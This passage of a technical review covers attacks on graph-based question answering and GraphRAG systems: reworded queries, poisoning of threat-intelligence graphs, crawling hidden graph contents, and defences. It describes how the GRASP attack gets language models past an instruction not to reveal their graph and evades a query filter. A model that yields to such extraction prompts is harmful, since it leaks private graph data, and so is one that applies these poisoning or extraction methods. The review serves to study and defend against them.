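A question can also mislead a system without containing any misleading evidence. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (August 2026) rewords questions over Freebase and checks against the graph that the right answers stay the same, so any new mistake comes from the system. This avoids the ambiguity in ROAR's wrong-answer tests.

One main type of rewording, the *relation synonym swap*, changes only the words for a relation, such as "played" to "portrayed". The other, *compositional restructuring*, reverses the order of the hops, uses another name for an intermediate entity, or adds a true condition about that entity. Adding a condition resembles planting evidence, except that the added condition doesn't rule out the right answer.

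The main system under test was GNN-RAG, which works in four stages. On ComplexWebQuestions it got 52.9% of the original questions right and 0.68% of the restructured ones. The researchers located the loss by giving the reasoning stage the restructured question together with the part of the graph retrieved for the original:

| Stage | What it does | Effect of restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | Matches names in the question to entities | Found a right starting entity for 57.8% of questions, compared with 57.4% before |
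| Subgraph retrieval | Selects the part of the graph around those entities | 52.08 points lost |
| Graph reasoning | Uses a graph neural network to score entities in that part | 0.14 points lost |
| Answer generation | Has a language model write the answer | No separate figure |

The retrieved part of the graph still contained the right answer for 74% of the restructured questions. The researchers conclude that retrieval had kept the answer but lost the links that lead to it. In the BusyBox case, this would be like retrieving credential reset without the link from Mirai. Synonyms did less harm, lowering accuracy to 20.3%, with about 31 points lost in retrieval and 1.2 in reasoning.

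These figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. Switching between active and passive voice cut accuracy to 0.51%, which is hard to explain as a change in how the system reasons about hops. The researchers also attribute the loss from synonyms to differences between subgraphs that start from annotated entities and those that start from entities the linker found. This suggests that the original and reworded questions ran on subgraphs built in different ways. A fair comparison would also run the original questions through the rebuilt retrieval stage.

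The researchers did run that comparison on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. With the subgraphs supplied with the dataset, the system answered 95.9% of the original three-hop questions correctly, and restructuring the questions lowered that by 6.9 points. With rebuilt retrieval and an automatic linker, it answered only 27.7% of the original questions correctly, and restructuring lowered that by half a point. The researchers take this as evidence that the weakness lies in how GNN-RAG retrieves from Freebase, which is to rank entities by how easily a random walk reaches them from the starting entities. But accuracy on unchanged questions also fell sharply with the rebuilt retrieval and linker, which is a reason to doubt that wording caused most of the collapse on Freebase.

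Other designs lost much less accuracy. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves small patterns of linked entities in one step, still answered 59.2% of the restructured questions. Reordering the question lowered the accuracy of GMT-KBQA, which translates questions into formal queries, from 36.9% to 31.9%. Inserting a misleading entity instead lowered it to 18.5%. This suggests that a stray product name in a threat hunter's question could do more harm than clumsy phrasing.

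The researchers also tried to repair the damage by supplying relation paths, sequences of relations that probably lead to the answer. For a remedy question, the path might be target-by followed by mitigate-by. A separate model predicts the path from the question, and the system passes it to the language model in the last stage. No retraining is necessary. With RoG as that language model, accuracy on restructured questions rose from 45.6% to 51.4%, compared with 56.4% on the originals, so the paths recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. They recovered a smaller share on WebQSP, where accuracy rose from 52.8% to 63.5%, compared with 80.6% on the originals.

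Those tests included only reworded questions for which the graph reasoning stage had proposed at least one candidate answer. RoG answered 45.6% of this easier group without relation paths and 51.4% with them, so the paths helped much less than a comparison with the whole system's 0.68% would suggest.

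## What the attacker must know, and copying a graph through its queries

In ROAR, the attacker chooses the false facts and bait using a surrogate graph, a partial copy of the victim's graph. Xi and colleagues argue that an attacker can realistically get one. Threat graphs draw on public sources and take in new reports from security blogs and news sites, all of which the attacker can also read. The attack also works without a complete copy.

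### Public sources and private additions

The threat graph in their experiments fits this argument well, because anyone can download the CVE records, ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database. A company's own graph would probably also cover its equipment, past incidents and purchased intelligence. An attacker whose trigger is Google Chrome may not need any of that, since much of what a graph records about Chrome's flaws is public. An attacker interested in a product that only a few firms use would find less public information.

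An attacker who reads the same sources as the victim still won't build the same graph, because the victim decides which relations to record, which reports to trust and when two names mean the same thing. CVE identifiers make flaws easy to match between graphs, but malware is harder to match because security firms often give the same program different names.

### How much of the graph has to match

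Xi and colleagues tested how complete the copy must be by giving the attacker copies that shared different fractions of the victim's facts. In threat hunting, ROAR's success fell little as long as the copy held at least 70% of the facts, and fell sharply only below 50%. For the medical and general graphs, the corresponding limits were 50% and 30%. The main experiments used copies with 70% and 50% of the facts, so they already assume that the attacker lacks much of the victim's knowledge.

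Xi and colleagues call the loss above the upper limits marginal, but their example is a drop of up to 0.15 in the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen answer on the general graphs. On Freebase, false facts achieved a HIT@5 of only 0.62 in the main experiment, and this fell by more than 0.39 with the smallest copies.

### Preparing with the wrong kind of model

Xi and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know how the victim's system represents queries. The attacker used GQE, which represents queries as points, to prepare the attack on the threat-hunting system, which uses boxes. For the medical system, which uses points, the attacker used Query2Box, which uses boxes. The table shows how much each attack raised the HIT@5 of the chosen answer.

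| Questions about | False facts, same type | False facts, different type | Planted evidence, same type | Planted evidence, different type | Combined, same type | Combined, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Remedies | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Diagnoses | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Treatments | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

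ROAR transfers across models, as Xi and colleagues conclude, but it is much less effective when the attacker guesses the wrong model. On questions about flaws, a wrong guess cut the combined attack's gain in MRR from 0.57 to 0.30. False facts lost the most effect in the threat graph, where they kept at most 40% of it. This is probably because the attacker selects them to move an anchor to a particular position, and a position that is useful in a model that uses points may not be useful in one that uses boxes. The search for bait also starts from a calculated position, but it can only follow links that are already in the graph.

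### A copy made by deletion

The overlap test was easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by deleting random facts from the victim's own graph, so every fact in the surrogate was also in the original, with the same names and relations. A surrogate built independently would also contain facts that the victim's graph lacks. The overlap percentages count only the shared facts, so they don't measure how much the extra ones would misdirect the attack.

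Random deletion also spreads the gaps evenly, whereas private facts are likely to cluster around particular products. In the small map, 11 false facts were enough to put the vendor patch first when BusyBox had two true facts. Suppose the victim's graph also holds two private facts about BusyBox, and the positions that fit them again average out to (0, 0). The same 11 false facts now move BusyBox only to (0, 2.2), and the query ends at (7, 3.1). Credential reset, at a distance of 1.6, still ranks ahead of the vendor patch, at 1.9. The attacker would need 21 false facts but could not learn this from the incomplete copy.

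### Starting from a few names

An attacker with no copy could build one by questioning the victim's system. Xi and colleagues outline how this would work if outsiders can send it queries:

1. Start with a few entities that the graph almost certainly contains, such as BusyBox.
2. For each one, ask which entities every possible relation leads to.
3. Add the answers to the copy and repeat the process from the new entities.

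They left copying the graph through its queries for later work and didn't test it. A copy made this way would use the victim's own names and relations, which removes much of the difficulty of building one independently. Their threat graph has 178,000 entities and 23 relations, so a complete crawl could take about 4.1 million queries, although an attacker who cares only about Chrome could stop after a few hops.

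A learned system still ranks entities when the graph has no answer, so the attacker must work out which answers to believe. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025), by ROAR's lead author, presents an attack called KGX that addresses this problem. The attacker first asks questions with known answers, along with deliberately broken versions of them, then compares the system's confidence scores to find a cut-off that separates real answers from guesses.

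### Finding what the service hides

KGX targets the part of a graph that its provider keeps private. For example, a provider might answer questions about published flaws but remove unpublished ones from every answer. Leaving the private entities out of training would be safer, but it makes the system worse even at public questions. On UMLS, a medical graph, training with the private entities raised the MRR on public questions by over 50%.

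Suppose the service hides all malware. If an attacker asks what mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox, the system can still return credential reset, because remedies are public. The attacker then knows that a hidden entity connects BusyBox to credential reset. A query that starts from DDoS attacks also returns credential reset through a hidden entity. To check whether the two hidden entities are the same program, KGX queries for the remedy to malware that meets both conditions, and merges them if the result is credential reset. Learned systems apply "and" only approximately, so this check can presumably merge two different programs by mistake.

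Merging is still essential. Xi hid 3,131 flaws and their 113,749 facts in a threat graph of 1.56 million facts. Without merging, KGX reported 94,490 hidden entities, most of them duplicates. With merging, it reported 2,826 entities and 125,199 facts, and 102,313 of those facts matched hidden ones. Precision (the share of reported facts that were correct) was therefore 0.82, and recall (the share of hidden facts found) was 0.90. The paper's headline claim of "over 94% precision and 90% recall" combines the precision for entities with the recall for facts.

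The attacker in this test knew half of the public facts and sent 500,000 queries. Xi also tried starting from only 100 known entities and reports acceptable results on the threat graph, especially when the attacker first spent most of the queries copying the public part. So the crawl that the ROAR paper proposed seems feasible, at least against a service that allows that many queries. Google's public knowledge graph service, for example, allows 100,000 free queries a day.

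Xi tested KGX on that service too. With a million queries, it rebuilt facts about medical topics with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.61. The test shows that the method can work on a large commercial system, but Google wasn't hiding those facts. Xi had labelled them private for the experiment and had collected the reference copy through the same service.

KGX recovers the structure of the hidden part of the graph but not the names in it. The attacker learns that an unnamed flaw affects a certain product and has a certain remedy, but must use other sources, such as threat reports, to identify the flaw. Xi expects such a copy to help with poisoning but didn't run ROAR on one, so it's unclear whether the copy, with its mistaken links, would work as well as the surrogates in the ROAR experiments.

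### Asking a language model for its graph

A GraphRAG system is easier to query because it accepts ordinary sentences. An attacker may not need a copy of the graph to poison the system, since in the attack by Liang and colleagues, a language model infers the relevant relations from the target questions alone. Copying therefore mainly threatens to expose the graph's contents.

Tang and colleagues rank attackers on GraphRAG by how much access they have. The weakest see ranked search results, stronger ones can also use the retriever's internal calculations, and the strongest can inspect and remove links in the graph retrieved for each question. The copying attacks described below need less access than any of these, because the attacker sees only the written answers.

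The first study of the problem, *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from 5,000 emails of the energy company Enron and from 5,000 online conversations between doctors and patients. Each test used 250 queries, and each query had one part that steered the search towards a topic and another that asked for the retrieved entities and relationships in full. Microsoft's GraphRAG, with the model Qwen-Turbo, revealed 74% of the entities and 74% of the relationships it had retrieved from the email graph. Ordinary text retrieval with the same model revealed 10% of the entities and 6% of the relationships.

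Those percentages describe what each query retrieved, not the whole graph. After 250 queries, the attacker had just over 27% of all entities in the health graph, and the total was still rising.

The study also found that GraphRAG leaks less of the original text than of the graph. In the email test, 195 queries produced passages copied word for word, but the copied text came from the emails themselves in only two cases. The rest repeated descriptions that a language model had written while building the graph. GraphRAG still revealed 727 phone numbers and other personal details, compared with 48 for text retrieval. On the health data, where the test looked for passages about named diseases, the two systems leaked about equally.

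### Getting past a refusal

A provider can tell the model not to reveal its graph. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* that such an instruction made GPT-4o-mini refuse nearly all earlier attacks that asked directly for entities and relations. When a model did answer, it often paraphrased. If "reports to" becomes "answers to", the attacker can't tell which relation the graph contains.

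Their own attack, GRASP, presents the copying as a routine data-processing task. It also asks the model to give each relation a record number, which discourages mixing records. Without the numbers, a model that had retrieved "A calls B" and "C calls D" might report that A calls D. Adding the numbers raised precision from 34% to 65%. GRASP then varies its questions based on earlier answers, and stops when new answers become rare.

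The test measured how well GRASP could recover every relation of a named entity with at most ten queries. Results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and here run from 0 to 100. On the Enron graph, with the instruction in place, GRASP scored 65.6 against GPT-4o-mini, 71.2 against GPT-5-mini, 73.3 against Qwen3 30B and 82.9 against Claude Haiku 4.5. With only three queries, it scored 63.2 against GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow the attacker's detailed instructions more exactly. The best models are now well ahead of all four, and they might follow the instructions even better or be quicker to recognise their purpose.

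When the attacker used each newly found entity as the next target, GRASP's F1 fell to 52.5 for relations two hops from the starting point and 33.8 for those three hops away, because mistakes in one round led the attacker to target the wrong entities in the next. Of the 634 relations in the test, 191 were not recovered by GRASP or any of the older attacks. Most of these rarely appeared among the few records that the system retrieves for a question, and the model can't reveal a record it wasn't given, however the question is worded.

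### Copying the whole graph

In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to copy entire graphs with the kind of outward crawl that the ROAR paper proposed, and they report recovering over 90% of the original graph. They attacked LightRAG, a GraphRAG design that searches by similarity, and Think-on-Graph, in which the model explores links step by step. The data came from hospital records and Freebase.

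The figure of 90% comes mostly from small graphs. Gu and colleagues cut both sources into pieces, and built each hospital piece around a single patient. The crawl recovered 92% of the entities in hospital pieces of 100 to 500 entities, but only 64% in pieces of more than 5,000. The Freebase results fell similarly, from 91% to 63%. A threat graph with 178,000 entities is far larger than most of these pieces, so we can't infer much from the 90% figure about how much of it an attacker could copy.

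Heavily connected entities caused much of the loss, because the system couldn't fit all their links into the text it passed to the model. A threat graph has many such entities, since a popular product can have hundreds of known flaws. Another weakness of the Freebase results is that language models were probably trained on much of the same information, so some of the "stolen" facts may have come from the model's training data rather than the graph.

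### Defences against copying

Xi tried two defences against KGX. The first hides the confidence scores and shuffles the answers. KGX counters this by running each query in both directions, from the product to the remedy and back. If the service returned at least seven answers per query, KGX still found nearly all the hidden facts in the threat graph, with a precision of about 0.74. Returning only one answer worked better, but it would often leave out answers that honest users need. The second defence adds random noise to the scores. Enough noise to stop KGX also cut the system's MRR on the threat graph to 0.2 or less.

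The instruction that made GPT-4o-mini refuse direct requests barely affected GRASP, and Gu and colleagues found that carefully written questions could override a similar instruction. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, more general warnings, mostly about sensitive content, did little even against direct requests. That study also tested limiting retrieval to records that closely resembled the question. At a strict setting, the system retrieved almost nothing, so the model answered from general knowledge instead of the graph. Summarising the records first reduced leaks when the attacker would take any data, but it could increase them when the attacker wanted a particular detail, because the summary sometimes emphasised it. Gu and colleagues cut the maximum answer length from 200 to 100 tokens (word fragments), which slowed the crawl on large graphs, but an attacker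 can ask the model to continue.

Song and colleagues had more success by changing the records given to the model. One defence gives every record the same number. Another, called Decoy, adds columns with false endpoints and tells the model to ignore them in ordinary answers. The table shows GRASP's F1 on the Enron graph.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 75.4 |
| Instruction not to reveal the graph | 65.6 | 73.3 |
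| The same, plus an order to reject copying attempts | 60.1 | 70.9 |
| Same number for every record | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Decoy columns | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Decoy columns and same number | 16.8 | 15.5 |

The lowest F1 scores overstate the protection. With both changes in place, Qwen3 still revealed 53% of the true relations, and F1 was low only because there were about ten false relations for each true one. An attacker who can check candidates against another source could recover many of the true ones.

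Monitoring the queries helped less. Amazon's commercial filter blocked 61% of GRASP's queries, but GRASP still reached an F1 of 47.1 because a few successful queries are enough. A limit of ten queries a minute had almost no effect on an attacker who spread the queries out and mixed in harmless ones.

Decoy also did much worse in a later test. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (Fu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) ran GRASP and a targeted version of GraphSteal against four existing defences, including Decoy, on three GraphRAG systems. On LightRAG, with questions drawn from Wikipedia, Decoy only lowered GRASP's F1 for relations from 84.3 to 80.1.

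Their alternative, RelGuard, changes the documents before the system builds its graph. For each relation, a language model lists ten that could plausibly hold between entities of those types, and the original may be among them. RelGuard then picks one at random or deletes the link, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−ε · d / 2)

Here d is the difference in meaning between the original relation and the candidate, from 0 to 1. Deletion has a distance of 1 by default. A smaller ε makes the choice more random. Suppose the original is among the ten candidates and the other nine each have a distance of 0.5. With ε = 5, RelGuard keeps the original 27% of the time, replaces it 70% of the time and deletes the link 2% of the time.

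This helps to explain why, in the same LightRAG test, RelGuard cut the F1 for relations to 40.9 but the attacker could still tell which entities were connected, with an F1 of 83.3 compared with 89.6 without a defence. The system's score on ordinary questions fell from 49.5 to 44.9. RelGuard's mathematical guarantee is loose at ε = 5. For two relations 0.5 apart, it allows a given output to be about 12 times as likely under one as under the other.

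RelGuard would also be a strange choice for threat hunting, because it could itself put false facts in the graph. In one of the paper's examples, it changes "Alice works at Company B" to "Alice founded Company B". The same kind of change could turn a remedy for Mirai into a tool that Mirai uses. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) similarly adulterates the graph to make a stolen copy less valuable.

### What a security team's graph gives away

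Copying the public part of a threat graph reveals little. The valuable information is in the private additions, such as links between flaws and a company's own machines. Xi mentions that MITRE accidentally published the network addresses of more than a dozen unpatched systems and later withdrew the addresses. A system already trained on those records could keep using them until someone retrained it, even if the graph no longer contained them.

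An intruder could also use links between people to decide whose account to steal. Song and colleagues give the examples of who owns a critical service and who can approve sensitive actions. One-hop copying, which GRASP does best, is enough to reveal either. GRASP's attacker could be an employee or someone using an employee's stolen password, so keeping the system off the public internet wouldn't prevent the attack.

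Even a graph without names can be useful to an attacker. If KGX finds a hidden flaw that affects Chrome and has a known remedy, the attacker learns that the team knows about an unpublished weakness and roughly how to fix it. Malware authors could also query the system about their own programs. If it returns nothing about a program's behaviour, the team has probably not recorded that behaviour yet.

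## False threat reports and the graphs that security teams use

In practice, an attacker will often have to plant false facts in a blog post, a tweet or a fake research report. Whether those facts reach a security team's graph depends on how the team builds the graph and who checks the text first.

### What threat hunters need from a graph

A threat hunter looks for intruders who haven't set off any alerts from firewalls or antivirus software. The hunter starts with an idea of what an intruder might be doing, often taken from a report on an attack elsewhere, and searches the network's logs for traces of it. Such a report might describe an email attachment that makes Outlook start a scripting tool, which contacts an outside server within thirty seconds. If that sequence proves a reliable sign of an attack, the team can turn it into a detection rule that runs continuously.

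Security teams call information about threats cyber threat intelligence (CTI). *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) divides CTI work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. Teams build the graph during processing, so a false fact that enters at that stage can affect the analysis and reach other organisations when the team shares its findings.

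Some clues about an attacker stay useful much longer than others. The "Pyramid of Pain", devised by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks them by how hard they are for the attacker to change. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal, 2026), an attacker can replace a file's hash (its digital fingerprint) in under an hour and an IP address in a day or two, but redesigning the way an attack works can take months. This is a good reason to record tools and behaviour in a graph as well as keeping lists of bad addresses. A false claim about behaviour can probably also do harm for longer, because nobody expects it to expire.

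### How reports become facts

A program can build part of a security graph without interpreting text. CVE records and entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue have identifiers and fixed fields, so the program can copy facts such as which group uses which technique. The rest comes from written reports. Simple pattern matching finds IP addresses, hashes and CVE numbers in these reports, but not who did what to whom. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* notes that extracting these relationships by hand is slow, inconsistent and hard to scale.

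An early system that automated this work was AttacKG, which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *AttacKG*, built from conventional language-processing tools. It works in five steps:

1. Find terms with a fixed format, such as file paths and CVE numbers, and temporarily replace them with ordinary words, because their punctuation confuses language software.
2. Label each entity as an actor, program, file, network connection, registry entry or something else.
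3. Link each entity to the nearest one in the same sentence, judging distance by grammar and word position.
4. Merge mentions of the same thing, such as "the malware" and "it", which joins the sentences into one graph.
5. Compare parts of the graph with templates made from ATT&CK's own examples, and label the matching parts with the technique.

AttacKG reached F1 scores (out of 1) of 0.887 for entities, 0.896 for links and 0.789 for techniques on 16 hand-labelled reports. It then found 28,262 techniques in 1,515 reports and used them to extend its templates. Li and colleagues argue that a few errors do no harm if a technique appears in several reports and the system parses most of them correctly. Using several reports protects against random mistakes, but much less against an attacker who publishes the same false story several times.

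Newer tests have had less favourable results. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point out that earlier studies had mostly used sentences or short paragraphs, and instead tested language models on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words. The models did badly even with no attacker involved. Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, had several systems list the ATT&CK techniques in 31 annotated reports from the TRAM2 dataset. The best older pipeline, which goes sentence by sentence, had an F1 of 0.614. GPT-5.5, given each report whole, had an F1 of 0.411 and a precision of 0.335, so about two in three of the techniques it listed were not among the annotators' labels. On a second dataset, AnnoCTR, GPT-5.5's precision for techniques was 0.648. The score evidently depends heavily on the reports and on what the annotators chose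 to mark.

Inconsistent names for attackers can also make false facts harder to detect. Jin and Shin note that different security companies gave the SolarWinds attackers, who hid malicious code in updates to the firm's Orion software, at least four names before the industry settled on one attribution. If a graph stores those names as separate entities, a false fact about one may go unchallenged because the facts that contradict it are attached to another.

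### A current GraphRAG system

Kabra and colleagues use Microsoft's GraphRAG to turn a threat report into a hunting plan with ready-made detection queries. They use GraphRAG's language model to look for actors, malware, techniques, vulnerabilities, domains, IP addresses, files and targeted sectors, then run a second pass for relations the first one missed. To write the plan, the system either collects the facts and passages around the most relevant entities (local search) or combines the summaries of groups of related entities (global search).

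Small defects in a document can corrupt the graph. In two of the nine reports the researchers tried, software had split vertical watermarks into single letters, and the model treated every letter as a possible entity. The researchers had to add a step to remove those letters.

They compared the system with ordinary text retrieval, using the same model and instructions to write each plan. In a close study of one report, on the Russian group APT28, they counted how many detections would still work if the attackers replaced every IP address, domain and file named in the report.

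| | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search | Text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections in the plan | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Still working after the replacement | 6 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 4 (29%) |
| Overall score out of 100 | 80 | 79 | 78 |

The percentages make the gap look wider than it is, because the text-retrieval plan had more detections to lose. A second language model gave the overall scores, and it rated all three plans 8 out of 10 for durability, which is hard to reconcile with the count. Across all nine reports, GraphRAG had the higher overall score on four and text retrieval on five, even though GraphRAG's score each time was that of the better of its two plans. Kabra and colleagues call this roughly a tie. Rewriting the instructions affected the scores far more than the choice of retrieval method did, adding 55 to 74 points on the APT28 report.

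None of these scores measures whether the facts in the graph are true. The closest criterion penalises invented indicators and technique numbers, and all three plans scored 10 out of 10 on it. But the instructions define a faithful plan as one whose indicators appear word for word in the report, so a plan that faithfully followed a fabricated report could also score 10.

### Why teams take in unchecked text

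Waiting for verified information can leave a team unprotected. Kabra and colleagues estimate that turning one good report into tested detections by hand takes two to ten engineer-days, while attackers often change the addresses it lists within 48 hours of publication. Most reports therefore never become detections. Official records can be even slower, as the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database shows. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work that found relevant tweets up to 148 days before the database disclosed the flaw. The typical lead is shorter, but such early warnings explain the appeal of social media as a source. By 2018, a system called CyberTwitter was already converting tweets into graph facts and issuing alerts from them, according to *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and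 colleagues, 2018).

A security team can accept reports only from a list of sources it trusts. Shafee and colleagues object that such a list is hard to keep current and that an attacker may break into a trusted source. The policy also works worst for the newest threats. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AuthRank* that few genuine documents discuss a threat that has just emerged, so an attacker's text faces little competition.

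Language models now also help analysts check threat reports. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts choose which open-source items deserve attention, research them and write their own report. It found that models often struggle to distinguish correct from incorrect information in this work. If a false claim survives all three steps, it then appears in a second, more respectable source.

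### One false sentence, from text to query result

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues traced a fake text from its creation into a knowledge graph. They further trained GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. The model then generated fake continuations from the openings of genuine texts.

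One result began with a real headline about the SolarWinds hack. GPT-2 added a fictional attack in which a user clicks an icon to connect a "service page" to a target. The researchers fed this sentence to software that builds security graphs:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Entity extraction | "SolarWinds hack" is a campaign; "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" are attack patterns |
| Relation extraction | The SolarWinds hack uses "clicks an icon"; the SolarWinds hack uses "connect the service" |
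| Changed graph | Both false facts stand beside true ones, such as the campaign's use of malicious code |

A hunter who wants to know how the SolarWinds attackers worked might run a query roughly like this:

```
SELECT ?pattern WHERE {
  SolarWinds_hack  uses  ?pattern .
  ?pattern         is_a  Attack_Pattern
}
```

The poisoned graph returned four attack patterns. Two of them, malicious code and the offloading of sensitive tools, came from genuine reports, and the other two came from the fake report. The reverse query, for campaigns that use "clicks an icon", returned the SolarWinds hack. Because the queries used exact matching, the fake report changed the results without any retraining.

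The fake added false answers to the result but left the true ones in place. It also gave the attacker little control, because GPT-2 produced whatever sounded plausible, whereas ROAR needs particular facts that move an entity in a planned direction. Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could swap chosen names or addresses into the generated text, but they left that for later work. They traced a single sentence, which they gave directly to the extraction software, so their demonstration doesn't show how many fakes would get past a filter or an editor.

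### Whether professionals notice

The same team asked ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters to tell fakes from genuine texts. The participants had between 2 and 30 years of experience, and 15 on average. Each judged 28 genuine samples and 28 fakes, of at most about 500 words, and nobody saw both a genuine text and the fake made from its first sentence. That produced 560 judgements:

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
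|---|---|---|
| Genuine samples (280) | 206 | 74 |
| Fake samples (280) | 220 | 60 |

The paper gives an accuracy of 36.8% and, in the next sentence, reports that 47.5% of the judgements were correct. The second figure matches the paper's counts of 266 correct judgements (206 + 60) out of 560, and is below the 50% that guessing would give.

The professionals accepted 79% of the fake samples and 74% of the genuine ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Greater suspicion wouldn't have helped, because they would have rejected real warnings along with the fakes. They had already rejected 74 genuine samples, a mistake that could leave a team unprepared for a real attack.

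The test was harder than normal work in that participants could not look anything up. A quick search would have exposed some of the fakes, such as one that called the Chinese hacking group APT41 Russian. But the test was also easier, because participants knew that some samples were fake, and a hunter reading a news feed has no such warning. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models, so polished writing is now an even less reliable sign that a report is genuine.

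Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, later ran a similar test with crowdsourced annotators and text from a more specialised language model. The annotators also couldn't distinguish fake from genuine intelligence, whether or not they had a background in computer science. This extends the result to more readers, but it doesn't show what experienced hunters would do if they had a search engine and a reason to doubt the source.

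### Attacks on software that processes reports

A fake report often has to pass a classifier that discards irrelevant text before it can reach the extraction step. Shafee and colleagues used chatbots to rewrite text unrelated to security so that it resembled a security warning. A specialised classifier wrongly accepted 97% of these samples, and ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%. Such text can flood analysts with useless alerts, and it can corrupt the classifier if the team retrains it on what it accepted. Even a perfect classifier would accept a false claim about Mirai, because it checks only whether a text is about security.

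An attacker can also edit descriptions that a system already relies on. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) targets a system in which ChatGPT-5 answers using stored descriptions of attacks. The researchers chose their edits by attacking a stand-in classifier. For port scanning, in which an intruder probes a machine for ways in, they needed to replace only five words.

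Jin and Shin made three altered versions of the 31 TRAM2 reports and kept the original labels as the correct answers. Their own system, ARBITRA, uses three specially trained models that propose techniques separately. It accepts any technique that all three propose and has the models argue for and against the remaining techniques. The table shows precision for the first two versions, which should add false techniques, and recall for the third, which should hide true ones.

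| Change to the reports | Score | GPT-5.5, before and after | ARBITRA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added false statements about techniques | Precision | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.722 → 0.662 |
| Mixed in passages from unrelated reports | Precision | 0.335 → 0.278 | 0.722 → 0.657 |
| Reworded true statements to remove telltale terms | Recall | 0.561 → 0.511 | 0.635 → 0.545 |

Adding false statements raised the number of wrong techniques GPT-5.5 gave for every right one from two to nearly three. Jin and Shin conclude that ARBITRA loses about half as much precision as GPT-5.5, which is correct if the loss is measured as a percentage of the starting score. In absolute terms, the two lost similar amounts: 0.069 against 0.060 for false statements, and 0.057 against 0.065 for unrelated passages. ARBITRA's main advantage is that it was much more accurate to begin with.

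A system that extracts a planted statement has, in a sense, worked correctly, because the report does make that claim. Debating the wording can expose a claim that the rest of the report doesn't support, but not a report that is false and consistent throughout. ARBITRA also never debates a technique that all three models have proposed.

Jia and colleagues tested their text-retrieval system with a fictional blog post. In their scenario, an attacker sets up a web domain for a future campaign and, before using it, publishes a made-up investigation that declares it harmless. Based only on that post, the system told a user that the domain was benign. When the team added a source-credibility score, the system replied that it didn't know. The researchers call their security examples illustrative because they used only about 300 excerpts. Still, all the attacker needed to know about the system was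 that it would probably collect the post.

### Polluted threat data in use

None of the well-known real cases closely matches the laboratory attacks. The nearest in method involves VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and from which many security products draw data. According to Ranade and colleagues, somebody uploaded mutated copies of a ransomware sample, and intrusion detection systems that used VirusTotal's data classified the copies as that ransomware family. McAfee's threat research team reported the case, and MITRE includes it in its collection of attacks on machine learning. The case shows that files uploaded to a shared service can change what other organisations' systems detect, but it did not involve a knowledge graph.

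In January 2021, Google reported that government-backed attackers had created fake researcher accounts and a blog about software flaws. The attackers' main purpose was to use the accounts to win researchers' trust and then infect their computers, though Ranade and colleagues present the campaign as an attempt to draw researchers away from credible sources. The case is good evidence that attackers will work to produce convincing security content, but weak evidence that they do it to corrupt threat data.

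False claims of stolen data come closer to polluting the threat feeds themselves. Shafee and colleagues describe how scammers on web forums announce major breaches and offer "fresh" data that is invented or copied from old leaks. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone has verified them, which wastes defenders' time. The scammers presumably want money or attention, and the damage to the feeds is a side effect.

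An attacker can get false information into threat reports without writing any of them. In the case of Olympic Destroyer, the deception led security firms to publish mistaken attributions. A graph built from those early reports could have recorded a false link to North Korea with a reputable source.

These cases show that shared threat data can be polluted and that attackers put effort into deceiving analysts. None of them shows that a false report changed the answers of a security team's knowledge graph. Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that such poisoning doesn't happen.

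### What a wrong answer costs

A fake threat report can lead a security team to patch the wrong machines. One fake that GPT-2 generated from a real vulnerability record named the right product but the wrong version. It also said the flaw gave an intruder extra privileges, when the flaw actually let the intruder run commands remotely. A team that searched its inventory for the false version would update machines that didn't need it and leave the vulnerable ones open. Even if the recommended fix is safe, the misplaced effort can cause harm. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, Ranade's team gives the example of a fake report about attacks on airlines' flight data. Analysts who chase its imaginary bugs may neglect a real weakness.

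False reassurance can be enough to make a security team miss an intrusion. The fictional blog post in the test by Jia and colleagues also advised readers to suppress alerts about the attacker's domain. If a team follows that advice, its tools may record the later attack without alerting anyone. This is worse than having no information, because a hunter who finds nothing about a domain might investigate it.

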